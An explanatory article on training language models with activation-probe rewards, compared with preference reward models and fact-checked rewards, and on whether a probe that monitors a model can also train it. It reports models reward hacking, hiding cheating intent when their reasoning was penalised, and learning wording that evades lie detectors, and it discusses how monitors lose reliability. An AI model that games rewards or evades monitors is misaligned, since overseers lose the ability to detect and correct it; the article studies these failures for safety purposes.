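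Overoptimisation also occurs with other kinds of scorers and in larger models, which suggests that this caution is justified. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained on grades from GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak grader. The policy's results on an independent medical test peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. With a stronger grader, the policy was still improving at the end of training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier recorded every response. Training on one weakened verifier reduced the true reward in every repetition.

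The tasks also differ, because a Countdown answer requires the model to calculate, whereas a factual correction depends mostly on what the model can recall. Poulis and colleagues found truth probes less dependable for arithmetic. But the Countdown probe was extremely accurate before training, so difficulty reading correctness from the activations can't have been the main problem.

No experiment has changed just one of these differences and kept the rest of the training the same. The Countdown setting would be a cheap place to start, since the two failed runs and their evaluation cost only about $185. One new run could take the activations from a fixed copy of the original model. Another could fit the probe on equal numbers of tidy and untidy solutions, both correct and incorrect, and a third could move the probe to the end of the answer.

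## Whether a probe that monitors a model should also train it (2025 and 2026)

A developer can also use a probe as a monitor, running it on a model's answers during testing or after release and investigating the answers it flags. In February 2026, Goodfire's plans to train models on internal signals started a public argument about whether a probe can serve as both monitor and reward. Critics fear that nobody will notice when such a reward fails, because the model will have learned to satisfy the probe that would have revealed the failure.

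A lie detector might at first catch 90% of a model's lies and wrongly flag 1% of its truthful answers. The developer then trains the model using the detector's score as a reward. The invented figures below show two possible outcomes.

| | Before training | Policy becomes honest | Policy learns to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are lies | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Lies that the detector catches | 90% | 90% | 10% |
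| Answers flagged | 9.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The share of flagged answers falls by the same amount in both cases, so a developer who sees only the flags can't tell which case has occurred. If the policy has learned to evade the probe, about 9% of the unflagged answers are lies, up from 1% before training.

### The precedent of written reasoning

The best-known warning of 2025 was about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, rather than probes. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models about to cheat on a task often wrote down their plan, in words as plain as "Let's hack", and that a second language model could flag them by reading the reasoning. When OpenAI penalised such thoughts during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong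 optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. If the raw reasoning is unfit for users to read, a separate model can summarise it.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that include a similar rule. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning but should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The reward can then depend on what the model does, and monitors can still read its reasoning.

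Developers can break this rule by accident, as OpenAI did when graders saw the reasoning in some training runs for its recent models. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Some training pressure on a monitoring signal therefore does not always ruin it, and the amount of pressure matters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checking during training and before deployment how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. OpenAI has also released datasets and code so that other developers can run such tests.

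Training against a truth probe is only partly like penalizing a chain of thought. The policy writes the chain of thought, so a penalty for "Let's hack" makes those words less likely even if the policy still cheats. A probe that scores only the final answer puts less pressure on the reasoning. Training still reinforces whatever reasoning came before a high-scoring answer, but the policy can't raise its score just by wording the reasoning differently.

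Whether training with a probe breaks OpenAI's rule against grading the chain of thought depends on which text the probe receives. The probe in the Countdown runs graded the chain of thought, because it read an activation at the end of the written reasoning. Goodfire's reward probes scored text meant for the reader. A developer who wants to keep using the reasoning to monitor the model could show the frozen model only the question and the final answer.

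### The argument over Goodfire's plans

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes much more than probe rewards. In its main example, a model trained on texts that do mathematics in pirate speech learns both the mathematics and the speech. Goodfire wants to identify which parts of each weight update concern the pirate speech and keep only the rest. Simply deleting those parts fails because the model learns the style another way. Goodfire's principle is "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes the updates), which means avoiding interventions that training would push the model to work around.

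The forum post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) called Goodfire's plan the "Most Forbidden Technique". The argument is that optimising a model against any interpretability technique eventually degrades the technique, because the model learns to do the same unwanted reasoning in a form that the detector misses. The discussion did not settle whether Goodfire's method of selecting parts of an update avoids this problem.

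Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of Wong's study of reward hacking, defends the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He points out that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want. Developers accept this for behaviour and avoid it for the chain of thought, and he sees no fundamental reason to forbid it for activations before anyone has measured the effects.

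A commenter replied that the important thing is to keep a detector out of training. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, they have nothing left to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many signals. If a linear probe breaks, a non-linear probe or a linear probe for a different concept may still work. Developers would need to test this for the particular probes they use.

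Nanda also argues that internal signals could specify goals that are hard to define from behaviour, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, or behaving well even when the model doesn't think anyone is watching. This is the most attractive reason to use probe rewards, but little evidence supports it. Goodfire's reward probes learned from Gemini's web searches, so they made an expensive check cheaper, but no web search can establish whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. A probe for this would have to learn from cases where researchers know the answer and transfer to cases where they don't. The results from the quirky models are somewhat encouraging, since probes fitted on easy questions also worked on many hard ones, but those experiments did not train a policy against the probe.

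Monitoring and training also conflict when a probe measures whether a model recognises that it is being tested. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track this recognition and set blocking thresholds. If the same probe also supplied the reward, training could bring a model's score below the threshold while the model still recognised the tests.

Nanda also argues that training tends to take the path of least resistance, which helps explain when a probe reward is likely to work. The probe has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to earn a high reward, but if the policy can earn one through desirable behavior, the probe only has to be harder to exploit than that behavior is to learn. The experiments so far fit this argument. The small Countdown policy could write tidier reasoning more easily than it could improve its arithmetic. Goodfire's policy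 could retract a claim when it couldn't correct it, and Goodfire expected good retractions to be easier to learn than good corrections. A probe reward should therefore be set up so that the policy can earn it with an honest response it is able to give, such as "I don't know".

Nanda also doubts that developers have much to lose yet. He trusts no existing lie detector, and he considers the use of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards (the reports published with new models) experimental. That argument has since weakened. In October 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that uses activation probes as its first layer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Frontier reinforcement learning runs skip this layer and go straight to an AI reviewer, so losing the probes would matter more for other uses of the models.

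The remaining disagreement is partly about who has to produce evidence first. One commenter expected companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone had already shown it taught models to hide. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily test for this, and called such testing a high priority. Goodfire says its solutions need extensive testing before anyone uses them in a frontier training run. Outside researchers can test a published method, but they can't easily check a private training run. The commenter's concern is therefore reasonable even if the research goes ahead.

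### What a frozen copy protects

Goodfire's main safeguard is to run the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model. For a linear probe, the reward is then:

`r(x, y) = σ(w · h₀(x, y) + b)`

Here h₀ is the activation that the frozen copy computes for the prompt x and the response y. The policy's weights don't appear in the formula, so a given response gets the same score at the first training step and at the last. The average reward on a prompt can change only if the policy changes how often it writes each response:

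`change in average reward = Σ [π_new(y|x) − π_old(y|x)] · r(x, y)`

The sum runs over all possible responses. It increases when the policy writes true answers more often, but also when it writes more of the false answers that the probe overrates. In this invented example, the policy takes the second route:

| Answer | Probe score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.8 | 50% | 10% |
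| False, plainly worded | 0.2 | 49% | 0% |
| False, in wording that fools the probe | 0.9 | 1% | 90% |

The average reward rises from 0.51 to 0.89 while accuracy falls from 50% to 10%. The frozen copy works as intended, since every score in the table stays the same.

The lie detector experiments show that policies can find such wording. Cundy and Gleave always ran their detector on the original model's activations, and some policies still learned to tell lies it missed. The detector relied partly on syntax. Under a very weak KL penalty, every answer followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and continued with a vague reference to the facts. The policy learned this wording indirectly, through the reward model.

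A probe that reads the policy's own activations can also fail because the activations change while the text stays the same. If the shares in the example stayed at their starting values but the score of the plain falsehood rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the average reward would rise from 0.51 to 0.80. Since no gradient passes through the probe, such a shift would be a side effect of other changes to the weights. One of Nanda's commenters guessed that reinforcement learning might do even more damage than a gradient through the probe, because it might teach a policy to hide from probes in general, while a gradient would mostly defeat one particular probe. Nanda considers this an open question.

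A frozen copy has only the information in the original model and in the text it processes. If the policy later learns that a drug is dangerous but tells a user it is safe, the frozen copy may have no information that contradicts the claim. A probe on the policy's own activations might detect the lie. It would therefore be sensible to use the frozen copy for the reward and reserve the policy's own activations for monitoring.

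A frozen copy is also different from a fixed probe, whose weights w and b stay the same whichever model it reads. Nanda is more worried about refitting the probe during training, for example every 100 steps, than about keeping it fixed. He expects that researchers could probably fit a new probe to a model trained against a fixed one. With repeated refitting, training would work against each new probe in turn and might produce a model whose activations no probe can easily read. A commenter objected that a model that stayed readable after one shift might stay readable after the next. Nanda replied that each refit adds pressure against being readable at all.

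That worry applies to probes that read the policy's own activations. If the probe reads a frozen copy, refitting it on the policy's latest answers corrects its mistakes on new kinds of text without pushing the policy toward unreadable activations. The developer must pay for new labels for each refit, and the policy may then exploit other mistakes in the probe.

### When a held-out probe is independent

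Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run at every step, whereas tests before release can be slow and thorough. Goodfire mentions sparse autoencoders for training, and activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) and AI agents that investigate a model's internals for testing. It acknowledges that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a change that defeats one tool could defeat others. It is more optimistic about activation oracles because they can recognise more complicated patterns.

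That flexibility makes success weaker evidence that the model itself represents the property, a drawback Belinkov's review described for large probes. The proposed split also helps less with monitoring after release, which must use little compute too. Developers will often want linear probes for that, and those are the tools most similar to a probe reward.

A second probe can miss the same lies as the first even if it was never used as the reward. Two logistic regressions fitted to the same activations and labels, for instance, will be practically identical. A developer should measure how many of the first probe's misses the second one catches. For example, two probes might each catch 900 of 1,000 lies. Of the 100 lies that the first probe misses, the second might catch 90 or only 20. Training on the first probe's score makes lies of the missed kind more common, so if the second probe catches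 only 20 of them, its overall detection rate could fall from 90% towards 20%. The developer can estimate this fall before training begins, although the policy may also learn to produce lies unlike any in the sample.

The second probe then has to work on the trained policy's own answers. Testing this requires another way to identify false answers, such as a program, fact-checkers or planted errors like those in the quirky models. Researchers can then compare the probe's detection and false-positive rates before and after training, using the same threshold. A control run with a different reward would show how much of any decline comes from ordinary fine-tuning. If the old probe fails but a newly fitted one works, the policy's activations still contain the information and the monitor needs refitting.

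Goodfire's finding that its reward probes still worked on the trained policy doesn't meet this standard. Goodfire tested them with one training seed and measured how well they selected among responses. If every score had fallen by 0.3, the selection would have been the same, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would have missed many responses it used to flag. The probe that flags false claims is closer to a held-out monitor because its score never entered the reward. But its scores determined which claims the policy trained on, and it learned from the same grader as the reward probes, so it may share their mistakes.

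Random checks can reveal evasion without a second probe. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's monitoring system sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its probes to further review. If the probes let 400 harmful cases through, the sample would contain about 20 of them. The reviewer must still recognise these cases, which is harder when only the model's activations reveal a lie.

Even a probe that never supplies a reward can lose its independence if developers use it to choose between training runs. If one in ten deceptive models passes the held-out probe by chance, a developer who trains 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one that passes, and may then release it as the safe one. Avoiding this takes discipline, because a developer who finds a problem will naturally change the training and test again.

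In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs for debugging and alignment. This differs from using a probe as a reward, but if OpenAI changes its training in response to their findings, the final check before release should use probes and data that played no part in those changes.

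## Probe rewards compared with preference-trained reward models and other rewards for truth

A developer who trains a model on a probe's score may no longer be able to use that probe as a monitor, so a probe reward needs an advantage that other rewards lack. The most common alternative is a preference-trained reward model.

| | Preference-trained reward model | Probe reward |
|---|---|---|
| What a label records | Which response a person or another model prefers | Whether a text has one property, usually truth |
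| Number of labels | Tens of thousands of rankings to 750,000 pairs | 398 to about 489,000 texts |
| Parameters fitted | Billions | Thousands to millions |
| Cost per score | One pass through a large model | Almost nothing if the activations already exist, otherwise one pass through a frozen model |
| Meaning of a score | Only differences between answers to the same prompt count | A probability, reliable at best on text like the training data |
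| Qualities covered | Many, combined into one score | Usually one |
| Heavy optimisation | Quality peaks, then falls | Quality can fall too, as in the Countdown runs |

The first row matters most. A preference label records a rater's approval, so when raters can't check a claim, the labels favour whatever convinces them. A truth label avoids this, but somebody has to establish the truth first. Macijauskas took his 10,000 labels from an existing dataset, while Goodfire had to pay for web searches. Questions that nobody can answer can have preference labels but not truth labels. A probe helps with those questions only if what it learned from easier ones generalises to them.

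How much compute a probe saves over a reward model depends on whose activations it reads. If it reads the activations the policy computed while writing the response, scoring takes almost no extra compute. If it reads a frozen copy's activations, the copy has to process every response, which takes about as much compute as running a reward model of the same size. Reading the policy's own activations is riskier, however, because they shift during training.

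Calibration matters most when the designer sets a fixed reward for declining to answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that equals the true reward plus a constant, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. If the constant is 0.3 and "I don't know" earns 0.5, an answer whose true reward is 0.3 earns 0.6, so the policy learns to guess rather than decline.

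A truth probe measures only one of the qualities a chatbot's answers need. Preference-trained reward models measure several, and *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces a benchmark that tests these models on six qualities. Developers who use a truth probe have to reward the other qualities separately, as Goodfire did with its checks for legibility and substance.

### What a few thousand weights can express

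Fitting fewer parameters takes fewer labels. A linear probe with d weights and a constant can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 points, even a random one, unless the points line up in some special way. With activations of 4,096 entries, a perfect fit to 4,000 examples therefore isn't evidence that the probe has found a real pattern. With many more examples, a probe can no longer fit random labels, so a good fit becomes evidence. Researchers can use fewer examples if they penalise large weights and test on held-out data, and Papadatos and Freedman needed only 398. A reward model with 7 billion adjustable weights can memorise far more examples, so its developers need more data to prevent this.

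The small number of weights also limits what the reward can express. Suppose that some users ask for facts and others ask for false statements to use in a quiz. Let a be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let b be 1 for a request for facts and −1 for a quiz request. A response is good if a and b match. A linear probe that reads only these two features computes:

`score = w₁·a + w₂·b + c`

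The scores of the two good combinations, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the scores of the two bad ones. No choice of weights can put both good combinations above zero and both bad ones below it, because 2c would have to be both positive and negative. Preference training can solve the problem by changing the layers underneath until one of them represents "does what the user asked". A probe on a frozen model can succeed only if the model already represents this.

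A probe can pick up a misleading correlation even though it has few weights, because a single direction is enough to encode one. The Countdown probe, which computes its reward as one weighted sum, rewarded tidy explanations. Large reward models have the same problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed.

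Limited capacity may even make the problem worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods and found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. These were whole language models, so the result is only weak evidence about probes.

### The closest direct comparison

A search for a study that gives a probe reward and a preference-trained reward model equal labels and equal compute found none. The nearest is by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*. Their method, SWIFT, reads the activations of the model that wrote the answer, at every layer and token. For each token t it computes two weighted sums, a reward r and a gate g that passes through a sigmoid. The answer's score is a weighted average:

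`R = Σ g_t · r_t / Σ g_t`

On Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, while the other reward models have 7 to 13 billion. Guo and colleagues fitted SWIFT on 6,000 questions per dataset with eight solutions each, a total of 48,000 labelled solutions, which they call "a few samples". Skywork, one of the other reward models, was trained on 80,000 pairs, or 160,000 responses. SWIFT therefore used less than a third as many labelled responses, a far smaller reduction than in parameters.

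The most informative comparison is with EurusRM-7B, because the researchers also fine-tuned a version of it on the datasets and generated solutions from their own experiments. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct, averaged over three models that wrote the answers and over choices among 4, 16 and 64 candidates.

| Task | EurusRM-7B | Fine-tuned EurusRM-7B | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
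| MATH (competition problems) | 51.0% | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.8% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 46.5% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Code comprehension | 50.8% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 73.8% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

On a sixth task, involving coin flips, SWIFT and the fine-tuned model nearly tied. On AQuA-RAT, SWIFT beat the original reward model by 26 points, but fine-tuning on the task's own data closed 21 of those points, so most of the gap came from the labels rather than from reading activations. On MATH, fine-tuning hardly helped and SWIFT was still 6 points ahead, so reading activations probably helped there.

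SWIFT won with far less computation. But its labels recorded whether final answers were correct, so the experiment can't show whether truth labels are better than approval labels. The experiment also tested SWIFT only on choosing among answers. The Countdown probe was good at that too, but it failed as a training reward. Guo and colleagues found that SWIFT gives unusually high or low values to numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer" and "boxed". They take this as a sign that it finds the important parts of a solution. A policy trained with SWIFT as its reward might learn to raise its score by placing those words well.

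Combining SWIFT with an ordinary reward model, by averaging their rescaled scores or comparing their rankings, raised accuracy further on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT. The two kinds of reward evidently make partly different mistakes.

### Overoptimisation since 2022

The standard measurements of overoptimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge a policy at every stage of training would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model took their place. It labelled the comparisons, the researchers trained other reward models on those labels, and they then optimised policies against these imperfect copies while recording the gold score. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

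`R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)`

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score peaks where the derivative, a − b − b · log d, is zero. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the score peaks with a gain of 1.36 at d = 2.72, which is a KL divergence of 7.4. The gain falls back to zero at a KL divergence of about 55.

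Larger policies were better overall but overoptimised by about the same amount. A KL penalty raised the imperfect reward model's score at a given divergence without improving the gold score. This is compatible with Cundy and Gleave's finding that a strong penalty kept policies honest, because the penalty can stop a policy before it passes the point where the gold score peaks.

The 2024 study of DPO and related methods found that the same formula fits them, even though they have no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less than the one before.

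More labels help only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grew roughly as follows, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows:

`performance ∝ √min(log M, K)`

Raising M from 10,000 to 100,000 increases its logarithm from 9.2 to 11.5, and the square root of that logarithm by only 12%. If K is the smaller of the two, the extra labels add nothing. For a developer choosing between 10,000 truth labels and 100,000 preference labels, the kind of label may therefore matter more than the number. But the law describes preference-trained reward models, and Yeung and Ramaswamy's two Countdown runs are too few to fit a similar law for probes.

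An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why quality first rises and then falls. A model gives one of three answers, with qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The third is rare, but it has a feature that the reward model wrongly rewards. The reward is 0.6 times the quality, plus 0.4 if the feature is present, so the three answers receive 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training with a KL penalty of weight β moves the policy towards probabilities proportional to `π_ref · e^(reward/β)`.

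| | Share of each answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78%, 13%, 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 14%, 0%, 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which is an improvement. With a weaker penalty, the rare third answer dominates. The calculation doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so it also applies to probes. A flawed reward doesn't always cause a decline, because an error does damage only if optimisation favours the overrated answers.

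Choosing among more candidates can have the same effect. On AQuA-RAT, Ministral-8B answered 56.6% of questions correctly with one attempt. When Guo and colleagues used the original EurusRM-7B to pick the best of 64 answers, accuracy fell to 27.2%, but when they used SWIFT, it rose to 78.0%. The fine-tuned version of EurusRM-7B also avoided the collapse, so the original failed because it had not learned to judge answers of this kind, not because of its preference-trained design.

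### Preference training and truthfulness

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that preference training improved truthfulness only slightly, and later studies of sycophancy suggested one reason. More recent evidence is mixed. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested RLHF as one of several baselines on factual questions. RLHF reduced Llama-3.1-8B's false answers from 54.1% to 49.6% when the model could consult retrieved documents. Without documents, false answers rose from 53.1% to 57.8%, and correct answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7%. The paper doesn't describe the baseline's reward model, so a better one might have produced better results.

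Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3-8B with a language model's 0-to-10 ratings of overall quality as the reward. The share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. The rater used no human preference data in this experiment, but like preference-trained reward models, it rewarded some false answers because they seemed good.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

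TruthRL itself needs no probe. A language model compares each answer with a reference answer, and the reward has three values:

- 1 for a correct answer
- 0 for an admission of ignorance
- −1 for a false answer

If the policy is right with probability p, answering earns an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is positive only if p exceeds 0.5, so the policy does best to answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

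The usual two-valued reward gives −1 to everything except a correct answer. If GRPO samples one admission of ignorance and one false answer to the same question, both receive −1, so both advantages are zero and the pair provides no training signal. A three-valued reward ranks the admission above the false answer, giving them advantages of 1 and −1. If the group also contains a correct answer, that answer receives the highest reward, and training favours it over the admission.

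Wei and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on four. Their truthfulness score is the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | False | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 37.7% | 54.1% | −16.4 |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | −6.6 |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 4.5 |
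| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 25.6 |

Compared with the two-valued reward, TruthRL lowered the rate of false answers by 28.9 percentage points (a 61% relative reduction) and raised the truthfulness score by 21.1 points. The rate of correct answers also fell by 7.8 points, so the policy declined some questions it could have answered. The score counts a lost correct answer the same as an additional false one, which suits uses such as medicine, where false answers can do harm, better than low-stakes uses such as quizzes.

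The reward for abstaining controls this trade-off. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 raises the break-even probability from 0.5 to 0.75, and lowering it to −0.5 lowers that probability to 0.25. On the training benchmark, the policy abstained on 33.7% of questions with a reward of 0.5, 24.0% with a reward of 0 and 15.4% with a reward of −0.5.

The grader's quality mattered just as much. When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model as the grader, the policy abstained on nearly every question. It gave false answers to 3.6% of the questions, and its score of −3.6 implies that it gave no correct answers. The policy trained with the language model grader also improved when two other models judged it, so the gain wasn't specific to one judge.

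TruthRL needs reference answers, which are rarely available for long answers. Chen and colleagues retrieved web documents for each prompt and had Qwen3-32B look for contradictions between the documents and the whole response. A response earned a reward of 1 if there were none and 0 otherwise. This reduced the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. In *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024) had scored each statement separately. They also rewarded informative statements to stop the policy from refusing to answer or writing very little.

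Probe rewards are usually continuous, which may be a disadvantage. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training on a continuous reward, the percentage of supported claims, also reduced false claims, but it lowered the score on a test of general chat quality by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the two-valued reward. They argue that partial credit lets a policy raise its reward by changing its style. The comparison may favor the two-valued reward, because they stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, and the continuous run exceeded that limit. Still, rounding a probe's score to 0 or 1 would be an easy way to remove the incentive to polish an answer that already passes.

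TruthRL and the 8-billion-parameter run by Chen and colleagues both used a KL penalty weight of 0.001, as did the Countdown runs. Their learning rate was ten times lower than in the Countdown runs, which may have helped. But a weak penalty evidently doesn't ruin training when the reward is based on checking the facts.

A probe could replace the reference answers in TruthRL. If the probe gives an answer a probability p of being true, the reward could be 2p − 1 for answering and 0 for abstaining. This design would depend heavily on the probe's calibration. If the probe outputs 0.8 for answers that are right only 40% of the time, the policy receives 0.6 for guesses that should average −0.2, so training favors guessing over abstaining.

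### Labels from the model itself

Another way to do without human labels is to have the language model produce them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels D that maximises:

`U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)`

P(D) measures how well a pretrained model can predict each claim's label from all the others. The model can infer the pattern if the labels follow truth, but not if they are random. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled "true". The weight α balances the two parts.

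The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs contradictions. It keeps changes that raise U and sometimes ones that lower U, which helps it recover from bad starting labels. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

CCS also relies on consistency, but it has no counterpart to P(D). The difference in accuracy is large:

| Task | CCS probe | ICM | Fine-tuning on supplied labels |
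|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking school mathematics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the better chatbot response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels were correct answers in the first two rows and single human judgements in the last. ICM's advantage over CCS comes partly from better labels and partly from adjusting the whole model, whereas CCS fits one direction. Fitting a linear probe on ICM's labels would separate the two effects.

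In a larger test, the researchers used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They fine-tuned a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet model on these labels to make a reward model, then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and the other did better on mathematics and code.

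The judge was a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so the result reflects general quality more than truth. The unsupervised reward model was also somewhat worse than the model it was compared with at predicting which response is better, at least when both used 5,000 pairs. But it beat a reward model trained on only 512 human labels by 6%. ICM is therefore most attractive where good labels are scarce.

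ICM's main weakness resembles the one that Farquhar and colleagues found in unsupervised probes. It finds whichever concept is most natural to the model for the task. When the researchers tested it on an undisclosed preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance. That failure is harmless, but "what most people believe" might also be more natural to a model than "what is true". ICM's high accuracy on TruthfulQA, which is full of popular misconceptions, suggests that this does not always happen.

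### When the output already gives the answer away

A probe may add nothing where a program can check the answer. One small 2026 experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic using a checker with a deliberate bug: it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found the bug by itself. After the experimenter made the sums longer and put the wrong result in the prompt as a hint, the model learned to copy it within about five training steps, and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

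A linear probe separated the copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But a program that compared the answer with the hint was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Just before the model began to write, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, too low to provide an early warning.

The experimenter then changed the checker to require several lines of working, hoping to produce a cheat that was harder to spot. None appeared, and the model's honest arithmetic improved instead. The experiment used one tiny model and single runs, so it doesn't show that hidden cheating is rare, but it does show that a high AUROC is no reason to use a probe until someone has tried the obvious checks on the text.

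### Tasks that suit a probe reward

The case for a probe reward is strongest when answers are hard to check and the model's activations contain information that its answers leave out. Good evidence shows that this can happen, even after reinforcement learning. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes models that gave the same verdict every time after training, although a probe fitted before that training could still read the truth from their activations. It also cites work in which fine-tuning damaged models' ability to say "I don't know", although probes could still tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

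A developer can't rely on one general truth probe for every task. *Honesty Is a Race* cites Taufeeque and colleagues' finding that, after reinforcement learning, a probe refitted for the task's own domain still separated hacked code from honest code, while refitted general deception probes did much worse.

Long answers on specialised subjects meet both conditions, because searching the web for every claim in every rollout is expensive and Goodfire's probes ranked corrections better than Gemma's written ratings did. Training models to admit ignorance is another promising use, since whether a model knows something is partly a fact about the model. The case for probe rewards is weak where cheaper checks exist, such as for arithmetic, code with reliable tests, and lies that contradict the prompt.

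Before training on a probe, a developer can measure how much the activations add by fitting a classifier on the text alone with the same labels. Guo and colleagues made a related comparison by fitting SWIFT on the scores a model assigns to possible next words, instead of on its activations. Average accuracy on MATH was 52.8%, compared with 57.5% for the full method. The difference is a rough measure of what the model represented but did not put into its output.
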